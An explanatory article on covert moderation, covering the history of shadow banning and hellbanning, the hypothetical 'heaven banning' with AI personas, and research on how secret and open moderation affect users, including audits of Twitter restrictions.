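# Synthetic social environments: covert moderation, bot-filled feeds and simulated communities

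## What is a synthetic social environment?

A synthetic social environment is an online setting in which an operator simulates some or all of the other participants, or secretly controls who can see and answer whom. The operator is usually the company or volunteer group that runs the platform, but it can also be an outsider with enough accounts to fill a conversation. Forum administrators have hidden troublesome users from everyone else since the 1980s, and automated accounts are a familiar part of social media. The term also covers replacing everyone a person interacts with by machines, without telling that person, which no platform is known to have done.

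To see how these practices differ, suppose a user posts a comment on a discussion site disputing a restaurant review. Ordinarily, the site's server stores the comment and sends it to other people when they open the page. A ranking system may place it low or leave it out of most feeds, but anyone who looks for it can find it, and any replies come from people who have read it.

A shadow ban doesn't change what the banned user sees. The server shows each comment to its author in the right place, with the correct time, but leaves it out of the page it sends to everyone else, so nobody else can read or answer it.

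In a bot-filled feed, the comment does reach other people, but many of the accounts that reply are social bots, which are partly or fully automated accounts that behave like users of the platform. Five replies that look like the views of five strangers may come from one operator. Such accounts make up a simulated crowd, a group that falsely appears to be many independent people.

Heaven banning is the hypothetical practice of secretly replacing everyone a user talks to with AI personas who agree with the user and praise them. It combines hidden comments with false replies. An AI persona is a character with a name, a profile and a manner of speaking, whose messages are written by a language model. If a user disputed a review because the soup had disappointed them, several friendly accounts would say it had disappointed them too, and no other person would see the exchange.

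An operator can therefore separately control who receives what the user says and who appears to answer. A shadow ban changes the audience, and the replies dwindle as a result. Bots can change the replies while real people still see the user's posts. Whether the operator tells the user is a third choice, and disclosure can make the same technical arrangement a product rather than a deception.

| Case | Who receives the comment? | Who appears to answer? | Is the user told? |
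|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | Other people, as the site's ranking allows | People | There is nothing hidden to tell |
| Shadow ban (narrow sense) | Only the author, and sometimes moderators | Nobody | No |
| Bot-filled feed | Other people, and bots | People and social bots, mixed | Usually not |
| Heaven banning (hypothetical) | Only the author and the system that writes the replies | AI personas | No |

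SocialAI, a 2024 app in which every follower is an AI persona, closely resembles heaven banning in its audience and respondents, but its users know the followers are AI. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) describes users choosing the types of follower they want before they post. Restrictions on real accounts also differ in whether users know about them. When Twitter began limiting abusive accounts in early 2017, it told the affected users, whereas forums that had used similar limits mostly had not (Fortune, 2017). Covert moderation means restricting a user or a post without telling the user, so the term covers the forums' practice but not Twitter's. European Union law now requires platforms to notify users when they restrict their content or accounts, in what is called a statement of reasons.

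In the narrow sense, a "shadow ban" means that the operator hides a user's posts from everyone except that user, as happened to the comment above. In the broad sense, it means any undisclosed cut in visibility. Visibility reduction is the neutral term for showing a post or an account to fewer people in feeds, search or recommendations without removing it, whether openly or in secret. Techdirt's *Elon Musk Still Loves ‘Shadow Banning’ Those He Doesn’t Like* dates the broader use of "shadow ban" to 2018 and attributes it to poor reporting. According to Vice, a fault that summer kept some accounts from appearing as suggestions in Twitter's search box. Other users could still read and answer the tweets, but prominent Republicans called it shadow banning. Twitter replied that it did not shadow ban, which answered the complaint only if the term was understood in the narrow sense.

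### The early history of the shadow ban

Histories of the practice usually begin with the "twit bit", a yes-or-no setting on a user's account in Citadel. Citadel was a family of programs for bulletin boards, the dial-up computers on which people left each other messages before the web. This account has the period roughly right, but the name is doubtful. The best evidence is *What was the first website to hide troll's activity to everyone* (waxpancake, 2009), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter in which several former bulletin board operators replied and a former Citadel user checked old source code. A version of Citadel from about 1981 had no such setting. Citadel-86, from a few years later, did have a twit bit, but it apparently sent the offender's messages to a trash room, which is cruder than pretending to publish them. GremCit, a variant from about 1987, had a "problem user"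 setting much closer to the modern idea. It hid the user's posts from ordinary members, but trusted helpers could see them and release single posts to everybody.

An older claim in the same discussion is harder to verify. Steve Estvanik, who supervised the development of a related program called Stonehenge, wrote that his team built a "twit filter" in 1983 and took the name from a Monty Python sketch. The surviving Stonehenge files date from about 1985 or 1986 and include no source code, though their manuals describe "problem users" in terms that seem to fit his account. The evidence therefore supports dating the practice to the mid-1980s, but the 1983 date relies only on Estvanik's memory.

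Releasing single posts may also have given operators a way to influence a user's behavior. Vice quotes someone who claimed to have run a Citadel board where the feature was called "coventry". Most users under it reportedly behaved worse for a while and then left for good, but a few noticed that only their helpful messages got replies and became useful members. This is an anonymous recollection and proves little about how well the method worked, but it suggests that some early operators were already choosing which of a user's messages the community would see.

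The term "shadow ban" came later than the practice. Rich Kyanka, who created the humour site and forum Something Awful, told Vice that its moderators invented the term in 2001. They used shadow bans as a joke on people who were deliberately provoking others, and went back to ordinary bans within a year. A participant in the MetaFilter discussion remembered Something Awful's word for it as "hellban", and Merriam-Webster's *'Shadowban' Emerges from the Dark* traces the term at least to the early 2010s, so the 2001 date rests mostly on Kyanka's account. Techdirt also credits Something Awful with the concept, but the Citadel code shows that the practice is older.

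By then commercial software was making the technique routine. Version 3 of vBulletin, a program for running web forums, had an option called "Tachy Goes to Coventry", after the British idiom for refusing to speak to someone. A reply in vBulletin's *Blanket Ignore. Possible?* explains that an administrator typed in a list of user numbers and the program in effect added those users to every member's ignore list, which normally contains only the people that member has chosen not to read. The ignored users still saw their own posts and threads.

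Fog Creek Software, a small New York company, gave the clearest explanation of why a forum would hide a person's posts from everyone but that person. In Joel on Software's *Building Communities with Software* (2003), co-founder Joel Spolsky explained that open bans failed on a forum that was easy to join because a banned person could register again. He thought requiring registration would drive away at least nine in ten potential posters. His own forum deleted unwanted posts and discouraged public discussion of the deletions. Michael Pryor, also of Fog Creek, described a different approach in Robert Walsh's 2006 book *Micro-ISV*. Pryor described the problem as "how do you get the person to go away and leave you alone". FogBugz, the company's project-management program, made the person's posts invisible to everyone else but left them visible to their author. Nobody would respond to the author's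 insults, so the author would lose interest and leave, with no reason to open a new account. Spammers who checked on their advertisements would still see them. Pryor called the method extremely effective but gave no figures.

Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, described three covert ways to sanction users in his 2011 Coding Horror post *Suspension, Ban or Hellban?*. The hellban is a shadow ban in the narrow sense. The slowban delays every page the user opens, and the errorban inserts random faults. Both drive the user away by making the site seem broken. Stack Overflow used open, timed suspensions, and Atwood had mixed feelings about the covert methods, which struck him as disingenuous. He reported that people in charge of large communities had told him they secretly hellbanned and slowbanned their worst users. He also described a variant he thought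 especially cruel, in which hellbanned users can see only themselves and each other, so any replies they get come from real people whom the operator has selected.

Hacker News, the discussion site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, adopted hellbanning in 2012 and later opened part of the mechanism to its readers. Posts from banned accounts went "dead", and only readers who had switched on a setting called "showdead" could see them. Altman (2015) and the site's moderator announced in *Two HN Announcements* that readers with a modest reputation score could now vouch for a dead post, and that enough vouches would restore it. They explained that banned accounts sometimes wrote good comments, filters misfired and users flagged things unfairly. The announcement let anyone learn how the site hid posts, but an author could still be unaware that it was hiding theirs.

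### Why silence gives the ban away

Pryor's method works only while the user does not know about it, but the lack of replies can give it away. Suppose three in ten of a person's comments normally get a reply, and each comment's chance is independent of the others. Ten in a row would then go unanswered about 3 per cent of the time, and twenty in a row less than one time in a thousand, so somebody used to conversation should become suspicious within days. A shadow ban is easiest to hide from people who seldom got replies anyway. If only one comment in fifty draws a reply, a hundred in a row will go unanswered about 13 per cent of the time. Administrators designed the shadow ban for provocateurs who want reactions, but these are the users it is hardest to hide from.

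Operators' recollections of how long targets take to notice vary about as widely as this would suggest. BankFodder (2019), asking a forum software company for the feature, wrote that targets often took weeks or months to realise. One reader who commented under Atwood's post on Coding Horror thought that only a stupid person could fail to notice, while another mentioned a Reddit user who had missed a hellban for three years. The same page includes a complaint that a secret ban made by mistake generates no protest and so never gets corrected.

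Users can also easily test their suspicions. Kyanka told Vice that a banned user could log out and look for their own posts, and a reader at Coding Horror gave the same advice, adding that friends with spare accounts could look as well. These are simple forms of an outside check, which tests what a user sees on a platform through a channel that its operator does not control. Logging out only partly qualifies, because the same operator still serves the page, so it is better to have a friend look from another house and report by telephone.

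An administrator wrote in XenForo's *Tachy Goes to Coventry* that when he used the old vBulletin option, members soon noticed someone had vanished and said so in a thread. He gave up and went back to plain bans. Two community managers on the podcast Social Media Clarity also objected to secret bans, arguing that the target finds out, feels cheated and returns angrier, while everyone else begins to see each technical glitch as a punishment.

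The old method lacked someone to talk back. One MetaFilter participant had supplied this by hand on a local bulletin board in 1991 or 1992. He set up a forum on a subject sure to enrage a particular troublemaker, gave access only to the two of them, and posted a single provocation. The man still noticed the silence and wondered aloud why no one else was joining in. He also mentioned the forum elsewhere on the board, which baffled the other users. The operator wanted to be rid of him, but keeping him content would have meant writing posts for every missing member, day after day.

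### Heaven banning and the missing replies

Language models remove most of that labour. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a program can keep a file for each character with a short description and past messages, send the model one file along with the user's latest comment, and publish the result under that character's name. Doing this with forty files produces forty respondents from a single model, which only has to run when one of them posts.

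The term heaven banning, a play on "hellban", is usually credited to Asara Near, who in June 2022 posted what looked like a screenshot of a New York Times article. Cosmos' *Under the banning of heaven*, written that year, describes the post and quotes the text. No earlier use is known, though one may have gone unnoticed on social media. The article was dated 8 August 2024, more than two years in the future, and its headline announced a controversial new policy at Reddit. It described Albert Tallan, who lost his job and vented his frustration on Reddit's forums. Other users mocked him at first, but the mockery gradually gave way to lavish praise, and he came to think of himself as a pillar of the community. But only he could see his comments, and the praise came from bots that Reddit's staff called "angels".

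None of this happened. Near presented it as fiction, but claimed that the language models of 2022 already made the practice entirely feasible. Cosmos agreed, and thought heaven banning might be a widely accepted way of isolating trolls by 2024, but as of December 2026 no platform is known to have heaven-banned anyone. The nearest known real case is a scam called OPCOPRO, in which fraudsters built a fake community around each victim.

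Near's claim is plausible for the flattering reply to a single comment, but much less plausible for the environment around it. The mock article is vague about how much of Tallan's Reddit is fake. In a simpler version, he would still read real threads, but his own comments would be hidden and the replies to them would be fake. He might then notice that the real participants never responded to anything he said, however warmly the others praised it. In a more elaborate version, which is how Cosmos reads the story, the operator moves him to a parallel site where every participant is a bot. No real participants would be left to ignore him, but the operator would have to keep a whole population consistent with itself and with the news for as long as he stayed.

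Computer security has older terms for simulating a crowd and for surrounding one person with it. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants in a network. In an eclipse attack, the attacker controls all of one participant's connections, as the expensive version of heaven banning would do to a person. One proposed defence is a personhood credential, a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, ideally without revealing which one.

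It is harder to say how reassuring the lack of known cases should be. A heaven-banned user would feel popular and have nothing to report, unlike a shadow-banned user, who eventually has reason to complain, so the absence of complaints is weaker evidence than usual. On the other hand, a platform could hardly run such a system without engineers to build it and a budget to pay for the replies, and any of the people involved could disclose it.

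## How does covert moderation work, and does it achieve its aim?

On an old forum, a comment reached readers only through the page it appeared on, so an administrator only had to hide it there. On a large platform, a comment can also reach people through search, trending lists, recommendation feeds or private messages. The operator can close any of these routes without changing what the author sees.

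### How posts disappear

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. When a moderator removes a post, it disappears from the subreddit's page, but the person who wrote it can still see it on their own profile. According to Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Reddit did not automatically notify users when their posts were removed, and most subreddits chose not to tell them either. Unless a moderator wrote to them, users could find out only by checking the subreddit's front page and noticing that the post was missing, so a removal could stay hidden without anyone intending to deceive them.

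Moderators can also leave removals to AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts against rules they have written. If they add a username to those rules, the program immediately removes everything that person posts in the subreddit, which amounts to a shadow ban in the narrow sense, limited to one community. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) attributes a sudden rise in removals to AutoModerator and related tools. In the archive it uses, removed comments averaged less than 0.03 per subreddit between 2011 and 2014, then 197 in 2015, with no similar jump in total comments. The earlier figure is so close to zero that a change in how the archive recorded removals probably explains part of the rise.

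Twitter attached labels to accounts. In 2020, hackers with access to the company's internal tools leaked pictures of a staff page on which some accounts were labelled "Search Blacklisted" or "Trends Blacklisted", among other things. The Twitter Files, a series of threads based on internal documents that Elon Musk, the company's new owner, had given to journalists, added more details in December 2022. Twitter's previous management had called the practice "visibility filtering", and another of its labels was "Do not amplify". These disclosures prove that the tools existed and that staff used them on particular accounts, including some prominent conservative ones, but they don't show how often or why. At least one label gave an account extra protection, by letting only a committee of senior staff make decisions about Libs of TikTok, a far-right account.

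A user whose account is missing from search still has followers, and some of them still reply, so a lack of replies is a much weaker clue than under a full shadow ban. If three in ten of a person's tweets usually get a reply and that falls to two in ten, the chance that ten in a row go unanswered rises only from about 3 per cent to 11 per cent.

Demotion in recommendations is harder still for an author to recognise. A recommendation system typically scores each available post for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. To demote a post, the operator can lower its score or exclude it from consideration. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its definition of shadow banning, under which platforms may avoid recommending certain content and profiles or hide them from the main discovery feeds altogether. Most posts score too low to be shown anyway, so an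 author whose post reaches few people can't tell whether it was demoted or just uninteresting.

WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, has applied the method to private conversation. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in tests that messages containing certain keywords, including "June 4 Tiananmen" and the name of the Tibetan Youth Congress, appeared as sent on the sender's phone but never showed up on the recipient's. A sender who gets no answer may well conclude that a friend is ignoring them. The classified-advertising site Craigslist has done something similar to advertisers. They receive a confirmation email and can see the advertisement in their own account, but it never appears in the public listings.

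### The case for secrecy

Michael Pryor gave two reasons for hiding posts, to deprive quarrels of attention and to fool spammers. Hojati and Nault (2025) add several more in *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*. Harmful posts spread more slowly, the platform can act without first writing an explicit rule, and fewer people appeal. Secrecy also makes automated filters harder to reverse-engineer, because spammers don't know which messages were blocked. If they were notified of every block, they could change one word at a time until a version got through, then send that version in bulk.

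That last argument holds only for spammers who don't check whether their posts are visible. A professional can easily open a second account and have a program look for each message. An ordinary person whose post was hidden by mistake has no reason to do the same. Secrecy may therefore fool careless spammers and innocent users more often than the people with the most to gain from beating the filter.

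The direct way to test whether covert moderation works would be to randomly assign rule-breakers to secret or open sanctions and compare their later behavior. No such experiment appears to have been published. Hojati and Nault note that the few empirical studies of shadow banning rely on interviews, surveys and experiments because data on hidden posts are not public. They use an economic model to examine whether secrecy is profitable, not whether it improves behavior.

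### When secret bans pay

In the model, users differ only in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and are spread evenly along it. A user at point x gains αx from posting, so more extreme people enjoy posting more. Everyone gains a fixed amount v from reading, but dislikes posts more extreme than their own. Without moderation, a user's total benefit is

αx + v − (1 − x²)/2

and the user joins if this is above zero. The platform has no competitors and lives on advertising, so its profit rises with its number of users. It chooses a threshold and acts against everyone above it. Open removal costs these users an amount c, which is larger than v, so they leave. Under secret bans, users don't know whether the platform hides posts, and all of them put the probability at θ. A user above the threshold then expects

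(1 − θ)[αx + v − (1 − x²)/2] + θ(v − c)

and will still join if the hope of being heard outweighs the risk of being hidden.

Hojati and Nault work through an example with v = 0.2, c = 0.3 and α = 0.3. With these values, their equations imply that an unmoderated platform attracts 47 per cent of potential users, all from the extreme end of the scale. The best policy of open removal attracts 63 per cent, all from the mild end. If users think there is an even chance of secret bans, a platform that uses them attracts 68 per cent. These are the mildest third and the most extreme 36 per cent, while those in between stay away. Slightly more than half of the platform's users then write posts that nobody else sees. The platform makes more money than it would by removing posts openly, and it sets a stricter threshold, so it also hides more.

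The paper concludes that secret bans are always at least as profitable as open removal when users share the same belief about how likely secret bans are, but its equations contradict this when suspicion is low. If users in the same example think the chance of secret bans is only one in ten, the platform attracts about 51 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent with open removal. Mild users join because they expect the platform to be hiding extreme posts, so a ban that nobody suspects can't attract them.

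Secret bans benefit users less than the platform. Users' combined benefit is higher under secret bans than under open removal only if their suspicions are moderate and they care enough about reading relative to posting, and it is never higher than with no moderation. Hojati and Nault also examine a version in which more extreme users are more suspicious, which is probably more realistic because provocateurs who are used to getting reactions notice soonest when the reactions stop. In this version, secret bans never leave users better off than the alternatives, and if suspicion rises steeply enough, the most extreme users leave and the platform loses money too.

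A more basic difficulty is how users form their beliefs about secret bans. The platform in this model uses them whenever suspicion is low or moderate, so a user who understood its incentives would be certain it was using them, and the outcome would then be the same as under open removal. The platform earns the extra profit only if users fail to work this out. The model also doesn't let mild users adjust their expectations based on what they see in the feed, although an extension lets users who have been hidden become more suspicious. In that extension, the platform may do better without secret bans even if suspicion was low to begin with.

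Hojati and Nault suggest that regulators define acceptable uses of shadow banning, such as against bots and spam, instead of requiring openness in general. EU law takes the general approach by requiring a statement of reasons. An exception for spam may be sensible, but their model provides little support for it, because all the users in the model are people who want to read and be read.

### Steering opinion by hiding posts

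The same secrecy would also protect an operator with worse aims than keeping a community peaceful. Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, asked how far a platform could shift its users' opinions just by choosing which posts each follower sees. In their model, each opinion is a number between 0 and 1. When someone posts, each follower whose opinion is within 0.1 of the poster's moves 0.3 per cent of the way towards it, and followers further away ignore the post. The platform can hide any share of a user's posts from any particular follower. Every day, an algorithm picks the connections whose suppression would do most to move opinions in the desired direction.

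They ran this for a simulated year on two samples of 30,000 Twitter users, one drawn from discussions of the 2016 American presidential election and the other from discussions of the French *gilets jaunes* (yellow vest) protests. They capped average suppression across all connections at 5 per cent, basing the limit partly on an audit that found 6.2 per cent of sampled Twitter accounts were shadow-banned at least once within a year. The comparison is loose, because 5 per cent of connections can involve far more than 5 per cent of accounts. When the goal was to raise the average opinion, it ended 9 per cent higher in the American network and 12 per cent higher in the French one than without interference. When the goal was polarization, the variance of opinions ended 40 and 60 per cent higher, respectively.

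The policy was also hard to recognise as biased. When the algorithm pushed opinion towards Trump, it restricted Republicans slightly more often than Democrats. When it pushed opinion in favour of the yellow vests, it restricted their supporters at nearly three times the rate of their opponents. Suppose a lukewarm supporter with an opinion score of 0.70 has a keener follower at 0.78. The lukewarm supporter's posts would pull the follower's score down a little, so the algorithm hides them from the follower, but it still lets the lukewarm supporter see the follower's posts. Many of the people it restricts are therefore on the side it is helping. An auditor who counted restricted accounts by party would miss the bias, or even conclude that it favoured the other side. Chen and Zaman recommend examining which connections the platform suppresses and which way the hidden posts would have moved their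 readers.

The opinion changes in this study were all simulated. The networks and starting opinions came from real tweets, but the study assumed a rule for how people persuade each other and left out the influence of television, family and other websites. It also gave the simulated platform exact data on everyone's opinion. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of what a real platform could achieve. The point about auditing is more reliable, because it depends only on mild supporters of a position sometimes softening the views of stronger supporters.

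### What open methods achieve

Research on Reddit gives little sign that telling people about a removal makes matters worse, as it should if secrecy is necessary. Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18 per cent thought the removal was appropriate, 37 per cent didn't understand the reason, and 29 per cent expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again. Those who had not been told made up their own theories of how moderation worked, which made them more resentful. Explanations may not have caused the better attitudes, since subreddits that explain removals may also be better run in other ways.

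Users' later posts matter more than their feelings about moderation. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) linked explanations for removals to users' later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations make users less likely to break the rules again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits to compare users who had seen an explanation for the removal of someone else's post with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one later posted and interacted more. A secret removal can't have this effect because bystanders see no explanation.

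Who sends the explanation also seems to matter. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million removals that Reddit moderators had explained between 2021 and 2025. Users counted as complying if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept having posts removed. Compliance was highest when the explanation came from a bot, and users were most likely to withdraw when it came from the moderating team's shared account. The type of offence may explain part of the difference, since moderators probably leave simple formatting mistakes to bots. Every removal in the data came with an explanation, so the comparison can't show how users would have responded to silence. But the result for bots weakens one practical excuse for silence, that volunteers don't have time to write to everyone.

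Platforms can instead show people the rules before they post, though this would be risky if knowing a filter's rules mainly helped people get around it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment in which Reddit users saw the relevant rules while writing. AutoModerator's removals fell by 34.9 per cent, and removals by human moderators did not change significantly overall. Among users who submitted something, however, removals by human moderators rose by 17.7 per cent, possibly because some unwanted posts that the filter would once have stopped now reached them. The worry about evasion therefore has some basis, but showing the rules still spared many users a removal.

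The most ambitious open alternative to covert moderation was to talk to people about their behavior. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large subreddits between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited users whose comments had been removed, and also rated as toxic by a separate program, to chat with a bot that "helps people to talk about their actions on the Internet". About 20 per cent accepted in the first wave, which mentioned the removed comment, and 9 per cent in the second, which asked more generally about how they behaved on Reddit. The researchers then randomly assigned the 893 volunteers either to a chatbot, running on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4, or to a control group that had no conversation.

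Many of the 553 conversations went surprisingly well. In the second wave, when the bots were more casual and lectured less, the share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 per cent, and the share with some hostility fell from 29 to 11 per cent. One participant admitted that they enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" from behind a keyboard, and others asked for advice and thanked the bot. Yet over the four weeks after the removal, people who had talked to a bot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how often moderators removed those comments, or how much they posted.

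Most people who post toxic comments do so only rarely, which leaves little room for improvement, and those with the worst records tended to have the most hostile conversations. The models were also far weaker than today's, and a typical conversation had only three messages from each side, so a better bot might still get better results. The trial can't show whether secrecy would have done more, because nobody in it was secretly banned. Participants who tried to provoke the bots soon got bored because the replies were always calm. This bears on Pryor's theory, since it suggests that people can lose interest in a quarrel even when the other side keeps answering.

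### What happens to people caught by mistake

Andy Bowen posted on Reddit for a year without anyone else seeing his posts. He kept going because he enjoyed contributing to discussions. "I just thought I was dull," he said in the BBC's *The Redditor who accidentally spent a year talking to himself* (2019). When he eventually contacted Reddit's support staff, they fixed the problem within about six hours. A moderator explained that he had been caught up in an attempt to stop attacks on the site, apparently because Reddit had linked him to an address or account it was blocking. Reddit had announced in 2015 that it would replace sitewide shadow bans with open suspensions, but Bowen's case shows that it still used some form of hidden restriction.

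The mistake lasted so long because Bowen didn't know there was anything to complain about. He naturally took the silence to mean that people didn't want his company. The mistake also affected someone on a diabetes forum who had posted what Bowen described as a cry for help. Bowen wrote one of the only two replies, but the person never saw it, and he was left wondering what difference it might have made.

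He took it well, calling the year "absolutely worth it", and more than 123,000 people upvoted his post about the mistake. Few people caught in this way can expect such a recovery. Hojati and Nault point out that reduced reach makes it harder to attract sponsors and advertisers, and Kojah and colleagues say shadow banning damages earnings and mental health. Someone who doesn't know a post was removed can't correct it and try again, and may repeat the same harmless mistake for months. The cause may not even be anything they posted, since Hojati and Nault cite reporting that Twitter has restricted accounts merely for being associated with other restricted accounts.

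Suspicion also does damage, whether or not it is justified. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* draws on interviews with two dozen people who believed they had been shadow-banned or who worked with such people. They repeatedly described feeling targeted by a mysterious group for breaking a rule they hadn't known about. Some of them may just have written unpopular posts. A platform that secretly restricts people can't easily reassure those it hasn't restricted, because a true denial sounds the same as a false one.

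### When platforms deny it

Platforms have often answered such suspicions by denying that they shadow ban. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) observes that they acknowledge automatic moderation but deny shadow banning, and the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* lists Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook among the companies that have distanced themselves from the practice or said it does not exist on their services. The head of Instagram said that shadow banning "is not a thing", and Kelley Cotter, a communication researcher, used the phrase in the title of a 2023 paper about what she calls black box gaslighting. A platform is the recognised authority on its own algorithm, and outsiders can't inspect it. Cotter argues that this lets the company make users doubt what they have correctly noticed, and makes well-founded criticism look like superstition.

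The platforms' best reply, which Twitter relied on in 2018, is that reduced reach is not a ban. The two do differ, because people could still read the affected tweets, whereas nobody could find Bowen's posts anywhere. Every feed also has to put some posts below others, and nobody is entitled to a place at the top.

But a low position in a general ranking is different from a label that staff or software attach to a particular account. A post can rank low because readers don't like it, and the author's next post may rank higher. A "Search Blacklisted" label keeps an account out of search results however good its next post is. People who ask whether they have been shadow-banned usually want to know whether their account has a label of this kind, and a denial in the narrow sense doesn't rule that out.

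## How common is shadow banning, and how do users find out?

About one in ten American social media users believes a platform has secretly restricted them within the past year. Tests of Twitter accounts found restrictions on about 2 per cent at one moment and on 6 per cent over a year. These figures don't confirm each other, although they are surprisingly close, because neither the survey nor the tests compared what users believed with whether their accounts were restricted.

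### What users believe

The one-in-ten figure comes from a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights non-profit. The questionnaire (CDT, 2021) was for adults under 70 who visited social media at least a few times a week. It counted people who said they knew or suspected that a platform had hidden their profile or posts from public view or from other users' feeds while everything looked normal to them. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* reports that 9.2 per cent of 1,006 respondents said they had been shadow banned, which would be about 93 people. The questionnaire set a quota of 300 such people for its detailed questions, so CDT presumably recruited more of them separately.

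In 2022, Thakur reported in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that 39 per cent of people who believed they had been shadowbanned blamed their political views and 29 per cent their positions on social issues. Men, Republicans, Hispanic people and people who are not cisgender were over-represented among them. Because the survey measured beliefs, it can't show why. Platforms may restrict these groups more often, but their members may also post more content that breaks the rules, or be quicker to suspect a ban when a post does badly.

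MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* breaks the CDT results down by platform. Suspicion was highest on Facebook, at 8.1 per cent of users, followed by Twitter at 4.1 per cent, Instagram at 3.8 per cent and TikTok at 3.2 per cent. A later British survey, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), found a much higher rate on TikTok. Of the 627 people surveyed, all of whom had posted there, 14.1 per cent reported that TikTok had suppressed their content. The two results are hard to compare because the British survey excluded people who only watch and set no time limit on the experiences reported. It also gave very few views as an example of possible suppression, although a video can get few views because it is dull.

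The British survey also asked about removals, which are easier for users to confirm. Among Black respondents, 20 per cent reported suppression and 11 per cent reported removal, compared with 12.5 and 12.3 per cent of white respondents. Only 45 respondents were Black, so the 20 per cent is nine people. TikTok's recommendations may be biased in a way that its removals are not, or Black users may more often expect such a bias and so interpret low view counts as suppression. Disabled respondents reported both removal and suppression more often than others, even among people who had posted on controversial topics.

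### What tests of Twitter accounts found

In April 2020, Erwan Le Merrer and two colleagues ran the largest test, checking more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for their paper *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. Their program checked each profile from the outside for three kinds of restriction. Under a suggestion ban, Twitter never suggested the account to users searching or mentioning someone in a tweet. Under a search ban, the account was missing from search results even when someone entered its exact username. Under a ghost ban, anyone who opened a conversation saw a notice that the account's tweet was unavailable, with no button to reveal it.

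An account counted as banned if the program found any of the three. Every account it flagged was less visible at that moment, so the count shouldn't be too high. But the program would have missed any restriction that didn't change these pages, such as a demotion in the feed.

The often-quoted rate of about one in 40 (2.34 per cent) comes from a group made up of randomly drawn accounts and the people they had interacted with. The draw covered only accounts opened before late 2015, and 93 per cent of those drawn were excluded because they had no recent interactions. The rate therefore describes active users and their contacts, not everyone with an account. It was much lower around celebrities (0.74 per cent) and members of the French parliament (0.50 per cent), and slightly lower around accounts that a monitoring site had listed as troll bots (1.97 per cent).

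Most of these restrictions were mild. Across all the groups, the program found 41,071 suggestion bans and 23,219 search bans, often on the same accounts, but only 3,681 ghost bans. The ghost ban, the closest of the three to a shadow ban in the narrow sense, affected fewer than one in 600 of the profiles.

Twitter had attributed such restrictions to bugs. Le Merrer and his colleagues tested this explanation by assuming that bugs hit each account with a probability of 2.34 per cent, regardless of its contacts. In a network of 703 accounts around one user, about 16 should then have been restricted. In fact 45 per cent were, or about 319, and the probability of that happening by chance is around 1 in 10<sup>315</sup>. More generally, an account with a restricted contact was itself restricted 9.3 per cent of the time, nearly four times the average. A model in which restrictions spread between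 contacts like an infection fitted the data much better than one with random bugs.

This disproves only the simplest version of Twitter's explanation, because bugs don't always affect accounts at random. If a faulty spam filter flagged a slang term, it would tend to catch groups of friends who all used it. A deliberate policy could produce the same clusters, either by targeting behavior that friends share or by penalizing accounts for their associations, as Twitter reportedly did. The clustering shows that something about these accounts or their contacts made shadow banning more likely, but not whether anyone at Twitter intended it.

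*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) used a public checking site, shadowban.eu, to test a sample of American accounts in six runs, and found that 6.2 per cent of 41,092 accounts had been restricted at least once. This is higher than Le Merrer's rate partly because six checks are more likely than one to catch a temporary ban. The audit also counted a milder restriction, which put an account's replies behind a "show more replies" button. According to *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), five of the six runs took place within six weeks in the summer of 2020 and the last in June 2021. The checks could easily have missed bans in the months between, so the true share for the year was probably higher.

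*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), the journal version of the study, covers about 25,000 accounts and describes shadow bans as relatively rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadow banned, and verified accounts were less likely. After accounting for incivility, bot-like behavior and network size, the 2021 audit found little evidence that Twitter restricted right-wing accounts more often. The role of incivility is unclear because the audit's text names it as a predictor of bans, but the accompanying table links it to fewer search bans and ghost bans.

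On Twitter, 4.1 per cent of users in the CDT survey believed they had been shadow-banned within a year, and an audit found restrictions on 6.2 per cent of accounts. The two groups may be largely different, since the restricted accounts often looked automated, whereas the people who suspected a ban mostly thought their opinions were the reason. Many users with a suggestion ban probably never noticed it, and many who suspected a ban may not have been banned.

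### What view counts can show

A post demoted in a feed stays online, so researchers have to infer the demotion from how many people see the post. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) divided each tweet's views by its author's number of followers in two collections of tweets, one about military aid to Ukraine from the winter of 2022–23 and one about the 2024 American election. In the Ukraine collection, the typical tweet without a link had 0.246 views per follower, while the typical tweet linking to a news outlet had 0.033, less than a seventh as many. In the election collection, the figures were 0.056 without a link and 0.012 with a link to a news outlet.

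Neither the political leaning nor the reliability of the linked site made a consistent difference to reach. Supporters and opponents of Donald Trump also had similar reach, as did the two sides of the debate over Ukraine. But some individual accounts differed sharply. The Russian state broadcaster RT got about a twelfth as many views per follower as the Kyiv Independent, although people who saw the two accounts' tweets shared them about equally often.

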